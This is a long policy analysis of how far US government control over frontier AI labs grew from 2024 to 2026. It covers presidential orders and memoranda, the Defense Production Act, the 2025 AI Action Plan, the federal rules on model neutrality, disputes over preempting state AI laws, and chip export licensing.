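# Is control of US AI shifting toward the state? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

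## What state command, lab autonomy and fusion mean

Private companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, train the frontier models in the United States, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies are called frontier labs. The federal government buys from them, tests some of their models and occasionally gives them orders. It has become much more involved with them since 2024, and observers disagree about whether this amounts to control.

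The events of 2026 are hard to fit into one story. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a feud with the company over safeguards on its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars or limits a supplier's products in government systems on security grounds. He also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic was the first US company to receive the designation. Officials had reserved it for firms from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* noted.

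By June Trump was talking about a partnership, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that the American public might receive a piece of the big AI companies and that "it would be a beautiful thing." Industry advocates had been discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pressed the idea on the administration for about a year.

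On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on internal risk reviews and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (NPR, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump had barred Anthropic from the federal government seven months earlier.

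The February order by itself would suggest that Washington was taking over the industry, while the September accord by itself would suggest that it had decided to leave the industry alone.

### Three outcomes, and two kinds of nationalization

Under state command, federal officials have the power to make binding decisions about what labs build, release or sell, and they use it. Under lab autonomy, the companies make those decisions, and the government is a customer, a helper or a bystander. Under fusion, government and labs depend on each other so heavily that neither can make the main decisions alone.

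Fusion is the least familiar of the three, though the defense industry comes close to it. The companies that build fighter jets have private shareholders but could not easily survive without the Pentagon, which has few other suppliers to choose from. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, forecasts a similar arrangement for AI, in which the labs stay in private hands, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

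These definitions don't depend on who owns the labs, whereas nationalization ordinarily means that the government takes ownership and control of a company. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, argued in a 2024 paper that the labs were unlikely to be nationalized. They pointed out that several of the companies running the labs were worth more than a trillion dollars each, that a seizure would meet strong legal and political resistance, and that officials who believe competition produces innovation would fear losing the US lead. Their main reason was that the government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply.

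Their alternative was soft nationalization, in which government control grows through many policy levers without full ownership. They described thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. To control training, for example, officials might first ask labs to report large training runs, then require advance approval for them, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban the work. To gain ownership, they might start with a minority stake or a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, then move to a majority holding like the one the government took in General Motors in 2009. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to use more of these levers as worries about national security grew.

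"Soft nationalization" is too broad a term. Its list of levers includes ordinary government contracts, and if every contract counts, any company that sells software to the Army is moving toward soft nationalization. The term also describes a process without specifying where it ends, since a government that kept adding levers could end up with command or with fusion. Analysts disagree about whether it fits what has happened since. It is still useful for separating ownership from control, because the government could hold 3 percent of a lab in nonvoting shares and control nothing, or own no shares and decide which models the lab may release.

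### Five questions for each federal move

To place a particular federal action, it helps to ask the same things of it every time.

1. Who makes the decision? The person who announces a policy may not be the person who chose it, and a lab may have proposed the rule that an official then signs.
2. Is it binding or voluntary? A decision binds a lab if the law penalizes refusal. On that test a "morally binding" accord is voluntary. The hard cases are requests from an agency that could hurt the lab in some other way. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to advanced models, whether or not any rule requires it.
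3. Has the government used the power, or does it only hold it? An unused power can still matter, because a lab that expects an order may give way before the order comes. But the president holds emergency powers over nearly every American business, and counting all of them as control would make the whole economy state-run. An unused power therefore counts for something only where there is evidence that a lab changed course because of it.
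4. What would it cost each side to walk away? This is the best test for fusion. If the cost is small for both, they are a buyer and a seller. If it is large for one side only, the other side has leverage.
5. Does the decision reach the development and release of models, or only the government's own use of them? Any customer may decide what it does with its own purchases. Deciding what everyone else can buy is a much larger power.

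In a hypothetical case, the Army pays a lab called Northlight $50 million for a year's use of its model, under a contract that forbids the Army to use the model to select targets without human review. Six months in, a general asks Northlight to drop that restriction. Northlight refuses, and the Army keeps using the model under the existing terms.

This is lab autonomy, even though the customer is the Army. The contract binds both sides only because they agreed to it, and either could have declined to sign. The Army could also refuse to renew, but has not done so. If Northlight earns $10 billion a year, losing the Army would cost it 0.5% of its revenue. The Army could move to another supplier in a few months. The clause affects only the Army's use of the model.

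The arrangement would be fusion if Northlight's data centers stood on federal land, 40 percent of its revenue came from defense work, and the Army had built its logistics around this one model and would need three years to replace it. The clause would be the same, but neither side could risk a serious dispute, and Northlight would consider the Army's needs before changing or retiring the model. It would be state command if a federal official instead ordered Northlight to withhold its next model from all customers until the Army had approved it, with fines for disobedience, and Northlight complied. That would be true even if the Army had never bought anything from the company.

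Real cases are harder to classify, mostly because of the fourth question. Labs rarely publish how much of their revenue is federal, and agencies rarely say how long a replacement would take, so what either side would lose by walking away is often an estimate. A single action can also be evidence of both state command and lab autonomy, for instance when it gives officials firm command over something narrow but leaves every important decision to the labs.

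### What a president can order

How much control the state has depends largely on the legal instrument it uses. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, on AI and cybersecurity is a typical example. He gave agencies tasks and deadlines, and had them set up a process for developers to volunteer new models for government review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agencies had to do this with money Congress had already appropriated.

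An executive order cannot create new funds, and it cannot impose a duty on a private company unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952, when it ruled against Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A new president can also cancel a predecessor's orders on the first day in office.

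A national security memorandum serves much the same purpose for the defense and intelligence agencies, and parts of it may be secret. Trump issued one on June 5, 2026, telling those agencies to work with industry so that national security staff could use the most advanced models. The president uses such a memorandum to command officials, and it affects the labs indirectly, through what those officials then buy and the terms they ask for.

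The Defense Production Act, or DPA, is different because it is a statute. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and through it a president can compel a company directly. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the three parts still in force:

- Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and to fulfill it ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.
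- Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the military needs.
- Title VII lets the president gather information about industry and set up voluntary agreements with companies.

The health department used these Title I powers in April 2020 for a $489.4 million contract under which General Motors made 30,000 ventilators. For AI, the Secretary of Commerce would probably hold the authority, because President Obama delegated to that office the Title I powers over everything outside a few fields such as food, energy and health.

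People who call for using the Defense Production Act tend not to mention its limits. The original act also let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labor disputes, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so a president would need another law to take over a lab. To use Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

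Title I covers orders and their priority. It is much less clear whether an official could use it to make a lab drop its usage rules or retrain a model. That question came up when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

The DPA also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and in December Congress extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A draft stopgap funding bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee published in August 2026 included another extension. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the act is probably still in force under a short extension.

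### The starting point in early 2024

At the beginning of 2024, the labs decided for themselves what to train and when to release it. Their main binding federal duty was to report, which President Biden had required in an executive order of October 30, 2023. An order alone could not bind the companies, so he based it on the Defense Production Act (DPA).

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a powerful model with possible dangerous uses, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and how it kept them secure. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try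 to make a model misbehave.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed without interruption would take about twelve days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

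The baseline is lab autonomy with a federal right to monitor. The reporting duty looks like the beginning of state command because it was binding and covered development as well as the government's own purchases. But nothing in the reporting section let officials stop a training run or block a release, so the labs kept every decision about their models. The Cairo Review argues that the rule nevertheless made it normal to treat frontier models as a national security matter, open to exceptional government scrutiny. That may be so, but Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so any habit of scrutiny that survived no longer had the rule behind it.

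In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forecast specific enough to check against later events. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the government would take over the leading AI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that AI was approaching superintelligence, and that once officials saw it as decisive for military power, they would refuse to leave it with a startup. He compared the result to the Manhattan Project, but allowed that it might look more like defense contracting or a joint venture than literal nationalization. Cheng and Katzke, writing partly in reply to him, thought the government was much more likely to gain means of control gradually than to consolidate AI development into one project.

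Aschenbrenner allows that his forecast could come true without the government buying shares in a lab, which makes it harder to refute. But if he is right, federal officials should have a decisive say by the end of 2028 in what the leading lab trains, who may work on it and who may use the result. A larger Pentagon contract would give them far less control than that.

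## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed NSM-25, a nearly 40-page memorandum on how the defense and intelligence agencies should use frontier AI and protect the industry that makes it. His October 2023 order had required the memorandum, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes.

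The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the fact that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government, and that private companies held much of the computing power and expertise behind them. Biden called for the government to work with those companies quickly, before rival countries caught up.

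### Orders to agencies and help for the labs

Biden wanted the security agencies to adopt frontier models faster. He gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI, and gave the group 210 days to propose changes to federal purchasing rules. The changes were meant to speed up purchases and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies also had to speed up approval of AI for national security systems, the computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

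Much of the rest of the memorandum was meant to help the industry. The White House chief of staff's office was to coordinate faster permits and incentives for data centers and the power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables that serve them. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments were to use all their legal authorities to bring in foreign specialists in AI and chip design, and agencies were to look for ways to process those specialists' visas faster. Biden also told several departments to invest in AI technologies under existing law and to work out whether they needed new powers to do so. On chips, he mostly set the goal that the United States should keep developing the most advanced ones.

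To protect the labs from foreign spying, the memorandum gave intelligence officials 90 days to review their priorities to better spot threats to AI and chip companies, and 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could most plausibly disrupt. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies, was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to training methods or other proprietary knowledge. This review carries binding power over companies, because a president can block a deal that the committee has reviewed. But Congress had granted that power long before the memorandum, and it doesn't give the government control over what a lab may build.

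### Which tests companies could refuse

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, the industry's main government contact for testing models before and after release. Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. The institute has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Tester | Risks | Type of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
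| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behavior without human direction, and automated development of other models that could do these things | Unclassified | Tests of at least two frontier models before release, by April 22, 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Ability to test, by February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological threats | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test, by February 21, 2025; first evaluations by April 22 |
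| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the AI Safety Institute | Biological and chemical threats | Classified | A plan for future tests, by May 22, 2025; an Energy Department pilot by July 21 |

A company could refuse all of these tests. The institute's target of two models was "subject to private sector cooperation," and the memorandum describes the other agencies' classified testing as voluntary too. If officials found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum did not stop the developer from releasing the model.

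The memorandum gave nuclear testing to the Energy Department because the department has the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answers could help someone design a bomb. Much of that knowledge is "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warhead stockpile. The department had to build facilities that could receive companies' models securely and run both automated tests and human red-teaming. Testers would examine a model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that might reveal abilities the original didn't show).

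The department had to complete its initial evaluations of a model within 30 days of getting access to it, but the memorandum gave the department no way to demand that access. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and whether anyone needed to take corrective action, for instance to keep restricted data from leaking.

### Limits on the government's own use

The rules for agencies are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Under it, agencies could not use AI to:

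- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar traits
- detect someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
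- infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove human beings from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

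Some of these prohibitions add little. An agency that "unlawfully" suppresses speech is breaking the law whether or not it uses AI. The rule on casualty estimates allows the practice under certain conditions. The bans on automated immigration rulings and on taking people out of nuclear decisions are firmer.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they took precautions. The framework presumed a use to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced:

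- real-time tracking or identification of people from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- the classification of someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job or immigration status
- decisions about immigration status
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally yield a weapon
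- malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk uncontrolled spread or physical damage
- finished intelligence analysis that AI alone produces
- activities that the White House budget office had already listed as risky for civilian agencies, when they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration.

By April 22, 2025, an agency had to assess the risks of any high-impact use, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. But its chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the precaution would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer had to report each waiver within three days to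 the agency's head and the president's national security adviser. AI used in hiring and other personnel decisions had extra safeguards, while autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

All these limits applied to agencies, and only when they used AI as part of a national security system. The framework expressly did not regulate anyone else's AI. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, likewise classifies the memorandum as applying primarily to government. The limits could still affect labs that supplied agencies, because an agency that couldn't inspect a model's training data had to get a sufficient description of it from the provider. But a lab that didn't want to provide that description could decline the sale.

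### What happened after January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order but did not revoke the memorandum. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI in January 2025, Shaw (2025) pointed out that Trump could rescind the memorandum at once and that its significance had become unclear. Days later, Trump ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) concluded that the memorandum would need re-evaluation too, because it had originated in that order.

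The 2024 memorandum seems to have stayed formally in force for another sixteen months, until Trump issued his own on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance." Trump would have had no need to rescind a memorandum that had already lapsed. "Associated guidance" almost certainly covers the framework, though NSPM-11 doesn't name it.

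The memorandum's timetable gave Biden little chance to carry it out. Only the deadlines of 60 days or less fell within his term. They covered the purchasing group, a coordinating group of chief AI officers, and the appointment of AI officers and boards at agencies that lacked them. The 90-day deadlines fell two days after Trump's inauguration, and every deadline in the testing program came after that.

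The institute probably met its target of two models early. By the end of 2024 it had published results of pre-release tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, although Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum. It is harder to tell from outside how many of the other deadlines agencies met, because their progress reports went to the president.

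The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum was replaced because it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The second criticism doesn't fit the memorandum's text very well, since Biden had asked for purchasing rules that would keep the market competitive and give the government a wide range of systems. It may better describe what agencies bought.

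NSPM-11 keeps the push for adoption and changes the terms for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can exempt a supplier it needs, for up to a year at a time. Unlike Biden's waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard, these exemptions let it keep a supplier that the policy would otherwise exclude.

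Readers disagree about how large a change this is. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two former officials. One of them, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change," because both presidents wanted fast adoption with human commanders responsible for the results. Michael Klare's view is even further from EPIC's. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), he reads NSPM-11 and the June 2 cybersecurity order as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies had a fair amount of freedom.

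EPIC has the stronger argument on written limits. NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't repeat the 2024 bans on automated immigration rulings or on removing people from nuclear decisions. It leaves the detail to a new governance policy, which the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue by September 3, 2026. A classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09 were due by the same date. Just Security described that update as still pending on July 24. It is unclear whether officials met the September deadlines or a further set on October 3.

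In late 2026, national security AI falls under NSPM-11, any detailed policies agencies have issued under it, and ordinary law. Two other sets of rules apply to the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, the Institute for Law & AI reports.

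### Control over the labs

Under both memoranda, the president decides how agencies adopt AI, and the labs decide what to train and release. Neither document gives outsiders a right to sue if officials disobey it. The 2024 memorandum imposed no new duties on companies. The 2026 memorandum has real consequences for suppliers, but these arise through contracts, so a lab that sells nothing to the security agencies can ignore them.

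It is also hard to say that the government is using the power to end contracts under NSPM-11. The government broke with Anthropic three months before NSPM-11 existed, so that break isn't evidence of the new clause's effect.

Giving up the labs' technology looks harder for the government than the legal text suggests. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the United States depends on a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." He sees the contract terms and the insistence on several suppliers as attempts to manage that weakness. If he is right, one condition for fusion is met, but fusion also requires the labs to depend on the government, and neither memorandum shows that they do. In 2024 a lab could turn down a test without losing anything the memorandum controlled.

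Nguyen also contrasts Biden's voluntary tests at a civilian office with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house, but the two documents mostly deal with different tests. Biden's voluntary program examined models intended for public release, while the testing methods in NSPM-11 are for AI that government agencies plan to use themselves. Biden had already left agencies responsible for evaluating those systems. The contrast therefore doesn't show that security officials now control public releases, which would be a significant change.

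The 2024 memorandum suggests that the labs are autonomous, with the government buying from them, helping them and testing their models by invitation. Its 2026 replacement gives officials more control over the terms on which they buy, but the labs still control the development and public release of models.

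## The 2025 AI Action Plan and federal rules on AI

When Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order in January 2025, he ended the labs' duty to report to the Commerce Department and imposed no new reporting duty. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed that December, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry." The White House had complained more mildly in July that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

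The July complaint appears in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered a new AI policy. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text.

### What the plan recommends

The plan has three parts, on speeding up innovation, building data centers and their power supply, and leading in diplomacy and security abroad. The White House (2025) counted over 90 policy actions in it, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. All of them are recommendations for federal agencies, so a company breaks no law by ignoring the plan. The main ones that affect companies are:

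| Effect on companies | Recommendations to agencies |
|---|---|
| Free them | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI; review Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders that burden AI developers; consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money; shorten environmental reviews for data centers |
| Help them | Offer federal land for data centers; give federal employees access to frontier language models; promote complete American AI systems abroad; help developers guard against hackers and insiders; fund research on how models work and how to control them |
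| Direct them | Buy only from language-model developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias"; arrange priority access to computing for a national emergency; control exports of more chipmaking components; explore ways to verify where exported chips are |

Much of the rest of the plan concerns workers, scientific data and the government's own use of AI. Few of the recommendations would let an official overrule a frontier lab. Under the plan, whether to release a model openly, so that anyone can download and modify it, is "fundamentally up to the developer."

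Agencies have taken many of the administrative steps in the AI Action Plan. By August 27, 2026, according to the Wilson Center, they had completed a public output for seven recommendations and partially carried out 54. They were still working on nine, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public records. Most of the evidence was guidance, task forces, solicitations, site selections and similar steps.

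### National security tests and emergency computing

Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does this "in partnership with frontier AI developers," so a lab can still refuse testing, as it could under Biden. Trump's June 2026 order also left testing voluntary.

The plan also has CAISI examine Chinese models for censorship, Communist Party talking points and hidden backdoors. The evaluations the Wilson Center lists are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Its auditors found no public record of how agencies use the results. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's focus on having CAISI and other agencies set standards with industry. Such standards would bind a lab only if a law or contract referred to them.

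The AI Action Plan directs officials to prioritize Pentagon-led agreements with cloud providers and other companies that would "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency. Defense One (2025) overstated this provision when it reported that the plan "grants the Defense Department priority access" to commercial cloud computing in a crisis, because a company has no obligation under the provision until it signs an agreement. If a company refused, the president might still turn to the Defense Production Act, provided he could make the findings the act requires.

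The agreements would mostly settle the details in advance, such as how much capacity the military gets and whose work stops to make room. In a war, a lab that rents its computers might lose capacity halfway through a training run because of a contract its cloud provider had signed. The Wilson Center's audit doesn't mention any signed agreement of this kind.

### The neutrality order

Trump turned the recommendation on ideological bias into an executive order the same day. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that meet two principles. According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), a "truth-seeking" model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must acknowledge uncertainty. An "ideologically neutral" model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "dogmas such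 as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order allows exceptions for national security systems, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes. Trump also wrote in the order that officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them to private customers, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

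In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply the order. Most of his requirements are about documents. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. They can ask for more but should avoid requiring vendors to reveal model weights, as ExecutiveGov reports. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An article in Lawfare criticizes the memo for lacking controls to ensure that models' output meets its aims.

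These rules cover only federal purchases, but they could change the models other customers get. A lab spends heavily to train a frontier model and then sells much the same model to all its customers. If an agency objects to a slant that comes from training, the lab may find it easier to change the model once than to maintain a federal version for years. Vague rules also give labs reason to be cautious about anything close to politics, because they can't predict what an official will call ideological. EPIC and its allies warned of this when they opposed a draft contract clause. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) goes further and describes federal contracting under the order as "an instrument for disciplining AI developers."

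But it would be cheaper for a lab to write separate standing instructions for federal users, or fine-tune a copy for them, and leave the public model alone. Northlight, the hypothetical lab with a $50 million Army contract and $10 billion in revenue, would be foolish to annoy its other customers to please the Army. It would be much more tempted to change the public model if it earned 40 percent of its revenue from the government.

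Nobody seems to have shown that the order has changed a public model. Researchers would have to compare models' answers from before and after July 2025, then find evidence that the order caused the difference. The second step would be hard because some developers would want the same changes without the order. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly opposes "wokeism," and *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* cites leaked standing instructions that told a model to "avoid any answers that are woke."

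There is better evidence that companies have changed the rule. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed an AI clause that included the neutrality principles. Palantir, a software company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. A contractors' coalition said its members could not guarantee the neutrality of models they merely operated. Some companies warned they might sell to the government outside GSA (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

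GSA conceded much of this. The final clause, mandatory from October 19, calls for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity and drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles." But GSA kept a right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content." Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant.

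Other agencies have their own versions of the neutrality rule. The Department of Energy (2026) adopted a mandatory policy in May, and on October 20 the Pentagon sent contract templates to its buyers. Pentagon offices must also comply with the White House directives, Harper reports, but each can adapt the contract language to the purchase. A vendor that objects to the terms can decline the sale, so the rule is a condition of selling to the federal government.

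### State AI laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explained in October 2026. The Action Plan took a fairly mild approach to these state laws, telling agencies to limit some funding for states with obstructive rules but not to interfere with "prudent laws."

Trump took a harder line on December 11, 2025, when he signed an order favoring one national standard over a patchwork of state rules. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI litigation task force, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025), and the Justice Department created it in January. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order also put states' access to federal broadband money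 at risk, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Trump also asked for a bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. The bill was to exempt child safety rules, most rules on data centers and states' own use of AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because it is only a president's statement of policy. Only the Constitution, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized can override state law. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks an existing federal rule. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado has become the test case in court, but no judge appears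 to have held that the order overrides state AI laws.

Congress has been reluctant to help the administration override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The administration asked Congress to preempt them again in March 2026, with a framework for national legislation. On June 4 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

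Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, though she thinks those gains could bring a federal standard.

Preemption formally moves power from the states to Washington. Suppose a state requires labs to report serious accidents, and Congress then forbids states to regulate AI development. Only the federal government could then require those reports, and until it did, each lab would decide for itself whether to report an accident. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have filled part of this gap with its audits, which would have given Washington some real power over the labs.

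Trump's order has no such substitute. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. If the task force won its cases under those conditions, the labs' freedom would probably increase more than federal control over them.

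### Chip export licenses

Export licensing is the clearest binding power the federal government has over the AI industry. A company that ships a controlled chip without a required license breaks the law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant the license. Since October 2022, it has used licensing mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

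Under Trump, officials have both loosened and tightened AI export controls. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case if the exporter met conditions such as outside testing in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Trump also wanted a cut of Nvidia's sales. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign sites need licenses too, a requirement that dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig.

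That left a gap. A Chinese lab could rent chips over the internet from a non-Chinese owner in a third country and never import one. BIS moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.
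- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. Linked data centers count as one.
- The rule follows a chip after its sale. An owner who later starts serving such customers above the limit needs a license as well.
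- Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."
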